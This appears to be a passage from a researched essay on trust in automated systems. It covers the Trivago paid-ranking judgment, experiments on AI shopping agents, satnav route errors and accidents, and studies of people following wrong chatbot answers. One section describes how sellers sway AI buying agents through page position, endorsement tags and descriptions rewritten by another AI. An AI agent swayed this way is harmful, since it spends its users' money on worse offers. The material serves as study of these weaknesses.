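The algorithm gave each offer a composite score and put the highest-scoring offer at the top. The inputs that mattered most were the room price, the fee and a "priority modifier" that adjusted the fee. The modifier depended heavily on a score that Trivago described as measuring the quality of the booking site's web page. Trivago called none of its staff to testify about how that score worked, and the judge would not accept the description without evidence. The calculation did not include free breakfast, free cancellation or other features of the offer.

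Each side called a computer scientist as a witness, and the two analysed Trivago's data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that the top offer was more expensive than the cheapest one in 66.8% of listings, and they agreed on the size of the price gaps. The table shows the share of listings in each band, calculated from their figures.

| How much dearer the top offer was than the cheapest | Share of listings |
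|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% | 9.4% |
| 10% to 20% | 8.6% |
| More than 20% | 2.7% |

The top offer usually wasn't the cheapest, but the difference was often small. For a A$200 room, the top offer was within A$2 of the cheapest in 63% of listings and more than A$20 above it in about 11%. Someone who wanted a decent price quickly did fairly well most of the time. But Trivago had promised the best price, and every error put a more expensive offer on top.

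### How much the fees mattered

The experts gave seemingly irreconcilable estimates of the fees' weight. Victor Bajanov, the ACCC's expert, trained a statistical model to predict which offers had won. In his model, the fee had a relative importance of 53% to 59%, and the room price had about 1%. David Parkes of Harvard, Trivago's expert, tested how the algorithm itself responded when he changed its inputs. He put the fee at 34% to 45% and the room price at 46% to 60%.

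Both can be right, because they answer different questions. Suppose three sites offer a room at A$199, A$200 and A$201, and the third wins because it pays Trivago the highest fee. In a record of many such contests, the fee explains who won and the price seems hardly to matter. Yet if the third site had charged A$260, it would probably have lost. Parkes compared this to renting a flat in his neighbourhood, where every landlord has to charge about the going rate to get any visitors. Natural light then seems to matter more than rent because the rents are all similar.

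Because the fee was a very significant factor under both methods, Justice Moshinsky did not choose between them. The most important finding for users, on which the experts agreed, was that fee differences best explained why a more expensive offer ranked above the cheapest. In 95.9% of these cases, the more expensive site was paying a higher fee than the cheapest one.

### A comparison that could only flatter

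Until November 2018, Trivago usually showed a higher, crossed-out price in red above the green one. Where the gap was at least 20%, it added a red box with the percentage saving. The red price was the lowest price from the most expensive booking site that offered the hotel, and it was sometimes for a better class of room. Most people would assume that another site was charging more for the same room. When the ACCC announced the eventual penalty, it said that the comparison was often between a standard room and a luxury one.

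Robert Slonim, a behavioural economist who testified for the ACCC, explained that a reference price of this kind makes the top offer look like a bargain, so users see no reason to search further. Trivago always took the reference price from the most expensive site, so the comparison would hardly ever have made the top offer look bad, however poor it was. Yet the comparison looked like evidence that the ranking had worked.

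In the court case, Trivago admitted that the crossed-out prices had been misleading. By then it had replaced them with a plain red price and added a note that the price might be for a different room type. Users saw the note only if they hovered over the price with the mouse. The judge found the new version misleading too.

### What the errors cost

Justice Moshinsky's penalty judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V. (No 2)* (Federal Court of Australia, 2022) gives figures for the whole period. Users clicked through to booking sites about 111 million times, and about 93% of those clicks were on the top offer. About 57 million clicks were on a top offer that was not the cheapest for that hotel.

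Sources give different figures for the loss because they measure different things. The parties estimated that people who booked through these more expensive offers paid A$36,985,090 more than they would have paid through the cheapest ones. That estimate included bookings that people later cancelled. Records from the travel company Expedia showed that 18.94% of the value of bookings was refunded after cancellations, so the judge reduced the estimate to about A$30 million. The ACCC's figure of about A$38 million appears to be the estimate before this reduction, although it is about A$1 million higher than the parties' figure.

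The clicks and the losses cover the same dates, and a loss of A$30 million over 57 million clicks averages about A$0.53 a click. Most clicks cost nobody anything, however, because they did not lead to a booking. Among booking sites that reported their bookings to Trivago, only 2.96% of clicks led to one. If that rate held for all 57 million clicks, they produced about 1.7 million bookings, and the A$37 million works out at roughly A$22 a booking.

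### Whether users should have checked

These figures allow a rough test of the checking rule. Suppose a user takes a minute to open and read the "More Deals" list and values her time at A$30 an hour, so each check costs her A$0.50. The average loss per click on a top offer was about A$0.36 before accounting for cancellations, so checking at every click would not have been worthwhile. But someone about to book the top offer could expect to overpay by about A$12, so one check just before paying would have been well worth a minute, as long as the list showed the cheaper offer.

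She didn't know any of this. If an error costs A$22 and a check costs A$0.50, checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above about 2.3%. A user who believed the advertisements would have put the chance lower. Not checking was therefore a reasonable decision based on what Trivago had told her, even though it was a mistake because of how the site really worked. An advertisement is poor evidence of reliability, but people can fairly expect a large company not to make false claims about its prices on national television.

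A user who compared prices for five hotels had a more than 99% chance of finding at least one top offer that was not the cheapest. But in most listings she would have found a saving of 1% or less, and would naturally have learned that checking wasn't worth the effort. Her chance of finding at least one price gap above 10% among the five hotels was only about 45%.

Users who didn't check other sites were unlikely to notice the error, since nothing about a hotel stay shows that another site was selling the room for less. From December 2017 the "More Deals" button showed the lowest price in the list in small black type, so a careful reader could sometimes have spotted a cheaper offer. Justice Moshinsky thought that many users would miss it or assume that the green offer was better in some other way. He cited figures showing that users clicked a top offer in 20 million sessions and had the longer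 list open in only 4.7 million. Nearly all of those sessions took place before the button changed, so they are weak evidence about the effect of the change. The 93% figure is better evidence because it runs to September 2019.

Slonim also gave two reasons why people stop at the first acceptable offer. Searching takes effort now for a later benefit, and any alternative is likely to be worse in some respect, a loss that people weigh more heavily than an equal gain. He based this on general research into how people choose, not on a study of Trivago's users. The arithmetic suggests that these biases aren't needed to explain what the users did, since a perfectly rational user who believed Trivago would also have stopped at the green offer.

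Trivago was in the best position to check its ranking because it already held the prices and could have compared them at almost no cost. But it earned at least A$53 million more from clicks on more expensive top offers than it would have from clicks on the cheapest ones. The extra revenue was about A$1 per click, roughly twice the average loss to consumers. A company with that conflict of interest cannot be the only one checking its own ranking. No single user had enough at stake to investigate, and users could not see the fees. The ACCC could legally demand information from Trivago, and consumers' combined loss of A$30 million was large enough to justify hiring experts.

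### Trivago's defence

Trivago appealed, and three judges of the Federal Court of Australia dismissed the appeal in *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020). The company argued that people who book hotels online know that offers differ and that they can sort, filter and click for more details. Cheaper offers were often on the page, so in Trivago's view nobody could reasonably have thought that the green one was always the cheapest. Trivago also argued that the green offer was a recommendation based on several factors, and that it had explained this on the site.

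The appeal judges answered that many listings showed no cheaper price, and that where one did appear, it was less prominent. Most of Trivago's explanations appeared only when a user held the pointer over a button. They mentioned "compensation" from booking sites, without making clear that Trivago received it or how much it affected the ranking. The judges found it hard to escape the conclusion that Trivago had chosen unclear language to avoid telling consumers how important the fees were.

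The judges also rejected the idea that users took the top offer as Trivago's opinion. They said ordinary users know that no person intervenes between the search and the results, and so expect an objective ranking that suits their request. This is close to Shirky's description of algorithmic authority, in which people trust a result although no human vouches for it. McMyler's account left it doubtful whether a hotel ranking counts as telling anyone anything, but the court treated the page layout as a statement that Trivago was vouching for and had to be able to defend.

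Trivago's most interesting argument was that the fees were a sign of quality. A booking site pays for every click, so it should bid more for offers that people are likely to book, and people are more likely to book good offers. Parkes had some evidence for this. In 85 listings where the top offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest one displayed, he found that the two usually differed in features such as free cancellation or breakfast. Where there was a statistically significant difference, it favoured the top offer.

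This argument deserves more weight than the appeal judges gave it when they called it "at best another distraction", but it doesn't justify the ranking. Parkes did not estimate what the extra features were worth, so nobody could tell whether they justified the higher price. He also could not include offers that Trivago had excluded for paying too little. And a site may bid more because it makes a larger profit on each booking, which doesn't benefit the customer. Patrick Smith, the economist who made the theoretical case for Trivago, had not tested whether higher fees went with better offers.

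### The penalty and the rule on paid ranking

In 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay a penalty of A$44.7 million. The ACCC had asked for at least A$90 million, and Trivago had proposed no more than A$15 million. Trivago argued that its profit margin in Australia was only 3.25%, so the extra A$53 million in revenue had produced about A$1.7 million in profit. Justice Moshinsky replied that the revenue was itself a benefit, because the company spent around three-quarters of its revenue on advertising, which brought more people to the site. He thought a penalty of A$15 million, half of what consumers had lost, would look like an acceptable cost of doing business.

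The A$44.7 million penalty was many times Trivago's profit from the conduct, but less than the extra revenue. The money went to the Australian government, and the judge had seen no evidence that Trivago had compensated any of its users. Trivago was therefore penalized for the ranking, but the people who had relied on it bore their own losses.

Australian consumer law prohibits misleading conduct and false claims about prices. A company that gives a misleading impression in large green type has to correct it just as effectively, and a note that most people will never open is not enough. The court barred Trivago for five years, until April 2027, from presenting a top offer as the cheapest or most attractive when it isn't. The ruling still allows a comparison site to sell its top position if it discloses this clearly.

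### Shopping agents

An AI shopping agent could let people check offers with almost no effort, since software can read a long list in seconds. This would help only if the agent judged the offers on their merits, and experiments from 2025 suggest that agents can be swayed by the same things as people.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and had AI models pick one for a shopper. In the simplest test, the products were identical except that one was cheaper. When the price difference was small, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 missed the cheaper product about 9% of the time. When one product was instead rated 0.1 higher, the model missed it about 15% of the time. On price, this is far better than Trivago's ranking, whose top offer was the cheapest only a third of the time.

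The researchers then shuffled the products at random and varied their prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each. GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time when the product was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. With Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, a seller whose product moved from the bottom row to the top could roughly double its price and still sell as much. With Gemini, the seller could raise the price by about 17%. The same kind of bias appeared when the models received a plain ranked list with no images, so the look of the page was not the cause.

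Labels also affected the agents' choices. If a product had a 10% chance of being selected, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, while an "Overall Pick" tag from the shop raised it to between 20% and 43%. Trivago displayed its top offer as prominently as an endorsement, with no tag to show that payment had helped put it there. An agent that responded to labels in this way would probably have chosen the offer more readily than if Trivago had disclosed the fees.

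Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, but telling them to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's endorsement, though some position bias remained. A user who wants the cheapest room would therefore do better to ask for that than for a good room.

Sellers can also influence an AI buying agent without paying the platform. Allouah and colleagues had another AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features. In three-quarters of cases this had no significant effect, but in one case it raised the product's share of sales by 23.6 percentage points. A rule requiring sites to disclose payments for ranking would not cover such rewriting.

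Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied a simulated market in which both customers and businesses have agents. The customers' agents search for businesses such as Mexican restaurants, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and place orders. The best models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but only when the search tool worked ideally, and they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a good offer. Taking the first acceptable offer is much easier to justify for a tired traveller booking a room than for a program that could wait a few seconds for other proposals.

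The models that have since replaced the ones in these experiments may well do better. In the mock shop, later models made fewer mistakes on the simple tests. But Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row in its preview version and the top row in its official release. A user who had learned to allow for the old bias would have been wrong about the new version, and nothing on the screen would have warned her. Allouah and colleagues suggest that developers or independent evaluators publish profiles of how each agent responds to position, price, ratings and endorsements. Whoever publishes these profiles would have to repeat the tests after every update.

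## Satellite navigation: a reliable system followed too far

Drivers using satellite navigation can see the road ahead, so they have more chances to notice an error than users of most automated systems. A hotel guest, for example, never sees the cheaper room that a ranking left out. Most drivers also have good reason to trust satellite navigation, since it has taken them to the right place hundreds of times. Yet some follow it onto footpaths, railway lines and broken bridges, partly because the software can work correctly and still produce a dangerous route.

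### How a route is computed

Navigation software treats the road network as a graph, in which the points are junctions and the links are the stretches of road between them. It uses traffic data and each link's attributes, such as its length, its surface and whether cars may use it, to estimate how many minutes the link takes to drive. The fastest route is the one with the lowest total estimated time.

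Suppose a driver at A wants to reach a petrol station at E, and the map contains these roads:

| Link | Minutes by car |
|---|---|
| A–B | 4 |
| A–C | 2 |
| B–C | 1 |
| B–D | 5 |
| C–D (single-track lane) | 8 |
| D–E | 3 |

A 2 km footpath also runs from C up the hillside to E. The map marks it as closed to cars, so the software ignores it.

The standard search method, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outwards from the start. At each step it takes the nearest junction it has not yet dealt with, treats the time to it as final, and checks whether going through it gives a quicker route to any neighbouring junction.

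1. From A, junction B is 4 minutes away and C is 2. C is nearest, so its time is final.
2. Going through C, the driver can reach B in 3 minutes, which beats 4, and D in 10. B is now nearest, and its time is final at 3.
3. Going through B, she can reach D in 8 minutes, which beats 10. D is final at 8.
4. Going through D, she can reach E in 11 minutes.

The route is A–C–B–D–E. The method never has to revise a final time, because any other route to that junction would pass through another junction at least as many minutes from the start, and no link takes less than zero minutes. Commercial services need faster methods for maps with millions of junctions, but they also look for the quickest route.

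Now suppose a map editor has wrongly tagged the footpath as a minor road, and the software assumes that cars drive along it at 40 km/h. The link from C to E then takes 3 minutes, so the search finds a route from A to E through C that takes 5 minutes instead of 11, and the driver is sent down the footpath. Every step of the calculation is still correct, and a programmer who inspected the code would find nothing wrong with it.

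Navigation software chooses routes with low estimated times. A map error that makes a bad track look fast is therefore more harmful than one that makes a good road look slow, because it can send drivers down the track rather than just adding a few minutes to their trip. The chosen routes will also contain more over-optimistic estimates than the map as a whole, so drivers have reason to be a little more suspicious of a surprising short cut than of a familiar road.

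Wrongly showing a road as closed can also cause trouble. Loupia (2026), in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes*, reported that in September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. In the example above, closing B–D by mistake would send the driver along the single-track lane and delay her by only two minutes, but a lane cannot carry a main road's traffic. Many of the people affected by the error in Scotland had not asked for a route. People in three Perthshire villages could not get out of their homes, and deCourville (2026), in *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland*, describes days of serious traffic problems.

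### What a successful trip shows

A driver who accepts a suggested route assumes that she can drive along it and that no other route would be faster. She finds out on every trip whether the route is drivable, but she rarely finds out whether it was the fastest, because she does not learn how long the other routes would have taken. An accurate arrival time shows only that the software predicted the travel time on the chosen route well. Years of daily success are therefore good evidence that the suggested routes are drivable, but very little evidence that they are the fastest.

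A Google experiment shows how little drivers can tell about how their routes are chosen. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes the six-month experiment in ten US cities. In each city, the researchers chose about 100 often-congested road segments and increased the penalty Google Maps assigned to them, so that it routed more drivers onto other roads with similar travel times. They switched the change on and off from day to day and compared the results. The change altered under 2% of trips. Speeds rose by about 2% on the chosen segments and by about 0.35% across all the roads affected.

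The altered routes took about 30 seconds longer on average than the fastest ones, according to unwire.hk's *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026). If a commuter's journey time varied from day to day with a standard deviation of three minutes, she would have to drive each of two routes about 290 times, over more than a year, to distinguish a 30-second difference from random variation.

Smith (2026) objected in *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent*, published in the conservative outlet RedState, that Google had not asked the drivers for consent. Half a minute is a trivial loss, and the drivers gained from the same policy whenever it cleared a road they were using. Still, an operator that can change what counts as the best route without its users noticing could do so for worse reasons than reducing congestion. The Trivago case suggests one such reason.

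Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app saved its users 6.5% of their travel time on average. Users whom it sent on a different route from their original one saved 12.5%, or two and a half minutes on a twenty-minute trip. The researchers worked for Google and used traffic conditions from the pandemic. Because they compared the app with what drivers would otherwise have done, the result shows that it helps but doesn't show that it always finds the fastest route.

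Whether a route is fastest also depends on how many other drivers receive the same suggestion. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (2024) simulated the recommendations of Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and TomTom and found that traffic concentrates on fewer roads when many drivers follow these recommendations.

Even a driver's evidence that routes are drivable covers only the kinds of road she has used. By the rule of thumb for clean checks, a thousand trips without trouble suggest that the satnav leads her somewhere undrivable less than 0.3% of the time. But if only one trip in a thousand goes up an unpaved track, she has tested the satnav on such a track about once.

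### The cliff above Todmorden

On 22 March 2009 Robert Jones, a 43-year-old from Doncaster who drove for a living, followed his satnav up a steep, narrow path at Todmorden in West Yorkshire. His BMW hit a fence and stopped with its nose over a 100-foot drop. Fry writes in *We hold people with power to account. Why not algorithms?* that Jones's fuel light was flashing and the satnav seemed to have found a short cut to a petrol station. Recovering the car took nine hours and required three quad bikes, according to The Register's *Italian Job sat nav driver cops £900 fine* (2009).

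Jones denied a charge of driving without due care and attention. Murphy (2009) reported in *Driver fined after satnav nearly takes him over cliff* that magistrates found him guilty in September 2009. They fined him £370, ordered him to pay £500 in costs and a £15 surcharge, and put six penalty points on his licence.

The remark people remember from the case, that Jones "slavishly" followed the satnav, came from the prosecutor, not the magistrates, as Techdirt's *Following Your GPS Over A Cliff Is No Excuse For Bad Driving* (2009) makes clear. Murphy's report gives the magistrates' verdict and sentence but no reasons, so it would be wrong to credit the court with a general statement about blaming satnavs. The verdict does show that following one did not excuse Jones from the ordinary duty to drive carefully. It doesn't clear the companies that made the device and the map, because the charge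 concerned only his driving.

Jones told the Huddersfield Examiner that he trusted the satnav because it "kept insisting the path was a road", even as the path got narrower and steeper. But the device was presumably using the same map entry each time, so the repeated instructions added no evidence that the path was a road, while all the way up he could see new evidence that it wasn't.

Made-up figures can show when that evidence should have outweighed the satnav's record. Suppose one suggested route in 10,000 leads onto a path that cars cannot safely use, and that every such path shows all three warning signs below. For each sign, the table gives the share of good routes that also show it, counting only those that have already shown the earlier signs.

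| What the driver notices | Share of good routes that show it | Chance that the route is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | – | 0.01% |
| The road is steep and narrow | 1 in 20 | 0.2% |
| The tarmac ends | 1 in 50 | 9% |
| The track is barely wider than the car | 1 in 10 | 50% |

The odds that the satnav's route is good start at about 10,000 to 1, but three observations are enough to cancel them. If continuing on a bad route costs £500 on average and turning round costs £5 of the driver's time, turning round is worthwhile once the chance of a bad route is above 1%. A driver can therefore reasonably continue up a steep, narrow lane, since such lanes are common in the Pennines, but should stop when the tarmac ends.

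Jones's fuel light was on. If turning back meant a real risk of running out of petrol, it might have cost him £50 on average, which would raise the threshold to 10%. On these figures he had an excuse for trying the first stretch of dirt track, but not for continuing as it narrowed. Turning round also gets harder as a track narrows, which is a reason to decide early. He could also have got out and looked, which would have been easier than turning back.

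A driver needs only to notice that the situation has changed, without calculating anything. That is difficult when it changes gradually and she has stopped asking whether the satnav is right. Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude fits Jones well. Each bend was only slightly worse than the one before, so no single bend made him question the satnav again.

### Accidents in the news

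Jones's case was one of many. Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017) found no official record of accidents involving navigation devices, so for *Understanding "Death by GPS"* they compiled their own from news reports. They searched for English-language stories from 2010 onwards, which excludes Jones. After removing opinion columns and repeated reports of the same event, they had 158 incidents, which two researchers trained in geography and computer science classified.

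Fifty-two people died in the incidents, 90 of which were crashes. In another 31 the driver got stranded or stuck, and 25 were long detours. On one detour, skiers bound for La Plagne in the Alps arrived in Plagne, 715 km away. In the remaining 12 incidents, people drove on the wrong side of the road or trespassed.

The researchers could identify what had gone wrong with the technology in 120 cases.

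| Technological cause | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Missing or wrong attributes of a road | 64 |
| Unclear instructions or display | 18 |
| Unsuitable or unexplained route preference | 18 |
| Confusion between places with similar names | 8 |
| Wrong coordinates for a place | 7 |
| Missing or wrong objects on the map | 5 |

The most common cause, as in the footpath example, is a map that puts the road in the right place but gets its properties wrong. In 30 of the 64 cases the map omitted or misstated physical features such as the road's width or surface, and in 17 the clearance under a bridge. Map makers seem to have added roads faster than they could record their properties.

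An unsuitable route preference can be just as dangerous, even when the map is right. A Canadian couple in Nevada chose the "shortest" route with no warning that it could include rarely maintained roads. Their device minimized distance, as they had asked, and sent them down one. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died.

Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half of them. One driver hit and killed a cyclist while using the zoom function. The suggested route may have been good in such cases, so counting all 52 deaths overstates the harm from trusting bad directions.

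Among incidents where the researchers could tell whether the driver was local, 78% involved drivers from outside the area. This could be because strangers have less local knowledge to check a route against, and so are worse at catching errors. But people also use satnavs more away from home, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge, and the figure can't separate the two explanations.

The study is good evidence of how these accidents happen, but it provides almost no evidence of how risky satnavs are, because news reports are a poor guide to how common the accidents are. Editors prefer deaths and strange stories to minor incidents such as a lorry having to reverse down a lane, but when a driver dies alone, nobody may know that a satnav was involved. Five English-speaking countries accounted for 97% of the stories. Many stories presumably rest on the driver's own account, and a driver who has just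 hit a bridge has a motive to blame the device. Above all, nobody counted the trips that went well or the accidents that satnavs prevented by keeping people from getting lost.

Lin and colleagues would prefer that map makers leave out a road until they have good data on its surface and clearance, and that the software take account of the vehicle and the weather. A sedan would then get no directions down a dirt road after heavy rain. This would move much of the checking from the driver to the company, which can do it once for everybody. They doubt that telling drivers to pay attention will help much, since general warnings are known to be ineffective.

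### Who answers for the map

Unlike Jones, who had several minutes of warning, Philip Paxson had almost none. He drowned on 30 September 2022 when his Jeep fell from a collapsed bridge in Hickory, North Carolina, as he followed Google Maps home from his daughter's birthday party. A year later his family sued Google for negligence, alleging that the company had known of the collapse and failed to update its map (Schoenbaum, 2023). They said that the bridge had been down since 2013, that a resident had reported it twice through the app in 2020, and that there was no barrier or light that night. They also sued the companies they held responsible for the bridge and its land.

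McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) sets out for business students two legal questions the case raises. One is whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care. The other is contributory negligence, a defence that in North Carolina can block a claim entirely if the injured person was also careless. That defence would probably have defeated a claim by Jones. It looks much weaker against Paxson, who drove onto an unlit bridge in the rain, in a neighbourhood he hardly knew. These details were still untested allegations when the family filed the suit in September 2023.

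The family also argues that Google's own traffic data would have shown that nobody had driven across the bridge for nine years. This is a strong point, because Google could check that data and drivers could not. If successful trips are evidence that a road is drivable, then years without any trips on a supposedly open road are evidence that it is not.

In November 2024 three men died in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh when their car, following a route on Google Maps, fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river. Police booked four engineers of the state's Public Works Department and an unnamed Google Maps official, according to the Deccan Herald. News accounts differ on whether the first information report, the document that opens a police investigation in India, includes the Google official. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* places the company's regional manager in it,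 while India TV (2024) lists the engineers and unknown persons there and mentions the Google officer separately. As of 25 November 2024 the case was still under investigation. After the deaths, Google removed the route and the department put up barriers.

In both cases a barrier would have protected every driver, with or without a satnav, so whoever controls the bridge has the most obvious duty. A map provider cannot inspect every bridge in the world. But once somebody has reported a collapse, the map is likely to be wrong, the error could kill someone, and checking the report takes little effort, so under the checking rule the provider clearly should check. The driver is the worst placed of the three, because checking would have meant stopping to inspect each bridge on foot.

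When drivers could have seen the danger, courts still hold them responsible more readily than anyone else. Cycling UK's *Satnav drivers sentenced following cyclists' deaths* reports that a man missed a stop line at a crossroads and killed a cyclist. He said in his defence that the satnav had not registered the crossroads, but he had pleaded guilty to causing death by careless driving, and he received 240 hours of community service and a two-year driving ban.

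Companies sometimes respond without a court's involvement. Google apologised after its app sent drivers returning from Las Vegas down a dirt track in the Mojave Desert in November 2023 (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). Apologising is not the same as accepting liability, and an Arizona sheriff was again warning people about the app in the summer of 2026. California's legislature has passed a bill that would require the state's transportation agency to study how navigation apps affect roads, safety and emergency response, and to report by January 2028. The bill was awaiting the governor's decision in September 2026, according to unwire.hk. The study would provide evidence about the apps, but the bill would not settle who pays when someone dies following a route.

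### Satnavs and the sense of direction

Drivers catch bad routes partly by knowing roughly where they are and which way they should be going. If satnavs weaken that knowledge, they also weaken one of the main checks on satnav errors. Lin and colleagues review three kinds of evidence that satnavs might have this effect.

Leshed and colleagues observed and interviewed drivers in 2008 and found that those using satnavs were less engaged with their surroundings. Aporta and Higgs argued in 2005 that satellite navigation had alienated many Inuit hunters from wayfinding skills that their communities had depended on for thousands of years. In a 2013 laboratory simulation, Gardony and colleagues found that navigation aids may impair people's sense of orientation and their memory of the places they pass through. They attributed this to divided attention.

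The laboratory experiment is the best evidence of cause because the researchers decided who got the aid. But it tested what people remembered of a route they had just taken. Someone who learns little about a town while following directions may still be able to find her way well without them when she has to.

The field studies come closer to measuring long-term skill, but they provide weaker evidence about cause. People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use a satnav, so heavy use could be linked to poor navigation even if the device did no damage. Among the hunters, other changes in how young people spent their time could also have eroded the old skills. To establish cause, researchers would have to randomly assign people to drive with or without a satnav for months, then test both groups without one in an unfamiliar place.

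Even the narrower finding about memory matters for checking routes, because a driver who follows instructions around her own town every day may learn so little about it that she is no better than a visitor at noticing when a route makes no sense.

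## Search results and chat assistants: what people do when the answer is wrong

Unlike a driver, who can see a bad road, someone who looks up a fact usually sees only text, and a wrong answer looks much like a right one until she compares it with another source. Researchers have therefore studied these errors by secretly reordering search results or making an assistant give wrong answers, then recording what people do.

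### From ranked links to a ready answer

For *In Google we trust* (2007), Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues gave college students ten search tasks each and tracked their eyes as they read pages of Google results. One group saw the results in Google's order, another saw the top two swapped, and a third saw the results in reverse order. The students strongly favoured links near the top, even when the text under them was less relevant to the task. Students given worse rankings examined the results more carefully but still succeeded less often.

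Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski repeated the experiment in Germany in 2016 and got a partly different result, reported in *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*. A result's position still affected where the students looked, but its relevance determined what they clicked. The researchers tested only 25 students and had them rate the relevance of the results after each task, which may have made them pay more attention to it, so it is uncertain how far people now follow Google's order against their own judgement.

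In both experiments the students had to open a page to find the answer, so they saw where it came from. Google now often shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, on the results page itself. In *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced a summary. When a page had a summary, people clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits and a source cited in the summary on only 1%. When a page had no summary, they clicked an ordinary result on 15% of visits.

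Summaries appear more often for long searches and for questions, and people might click less on those searches anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, reanalysed the same records and found that the gap in clicks remained after they accounted for the type of search and for differences between people. They could not tell whether the summaries caused it.

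In an experiment in early 2026, Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 people in the US and randomly assigned some of them to use a browser extension that removed Google's AI summaries without leaving a visible gap (*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, 2026). On searches that triggered a summary, people who saw it clicked an average of 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. Agarwal and Sen later estimated that the summaries reduced clicks by 39.8% and increased searches with no click by 34.5%. The summaries made no measurable difference to how easy people found it to get information or how good they thought the results were.

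As many as 68% of US searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without the user visiting a public website, according to an analysis by the research firm SparkToro cited in UCLA Anderson Review. That figure covers searches of every kind, so summaries can explain only part of it.

Checking has not necessarily fallen as much as clicking, because before there were summaries, most people who clicked were presumably looking for an answer rather than checking one they already had. The 1% figure is better evidence about checking, since opening a cited page is the most direct way to check a summary, although a user can also compare it with the text of the links below. Checking matters little for a film's running time, but more for health advice. Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by Hu and colleagues, which found AI Overviews on 84% of results pages about baby care and pregnancy. The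 summaries gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

### An assistant that was wrong half the time

Browsing records don't show whether the answers people accepted were right. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled whether the answers were right. They adapted the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

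Participants with an assistant could choose to consult OpenAI's GPT-4o in a chat window next to the puzzle. Hidden prompts made the assistant give the right answer on about half of the puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer on the others, with a short explanation either way. Across the three experiments and a small extra online sample, 1,372 participants made 9,593 attempts at individual puzzles (trials).

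In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant, which they consulted on just over half of the puzzles. People working alone got 45.8% right. People with the assistant got 71.0% right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. Compared with working alone, that is a gain of 25 points and a loss of 14 (15 in Shaw and Nave's abstract).

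When people consulted the assistant, they followed it 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People who said they trusted AI were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who did better on a two-minute intelligence test were less likely to.

The assistant also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for people working alone. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

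The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Working alone, people got 47% right without a time limit and 33% with one. Under the time limit, those who consulted the assistant at least twice got 71% right when its advice was correct and 12% when it was wrong. A good assistant can therefore make up for a lack of time, though people who chose to consult it may have differed from those who did not. The time limit had no reliable effect on how often people followed wrong advice. But people who rejected wrong advice were less likely to find the right answer themselves when they had a time limit, presumably because they ran out of time.

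In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20% for people without the payment and feedback. They also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92% against 88%), so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still followed most of the wrong advice. We can't tell how much of the difference came from the money and how much from the feedback, because the same people got both.

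### Offloading and surrender

Shaw and Nave distinguish two ways of using an assistant. Cognitive offloading means giving a tool part of the work while still thinking about the problem, as with a calculator. Cognitive surrender means adopting the tool's answer as one's own with little or no scrutiny. They say this happens particularly when the answer is fluent, sounds confident or takes little effort to get.

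To measure this, they looked at the trials in which someone consulted the assistant and it was wrong. They counted following the wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and finding the right one as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73% of these trials were surrender and 20% were offloading. In the other 7%, people rejected the assistant's answer but gave a different wrong one. With payment and feedback, surrender fell to 58% and offloading rose to 37%.

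This measure shows what people answered, but not whether they thought about it. The assistant gave the same wrong answer that people are often tempted to give without help. Someone who had already concluded that the ball costs 10 cents, and then saw the assistant agree, would count as having surrendered even though she had done her own thinking.

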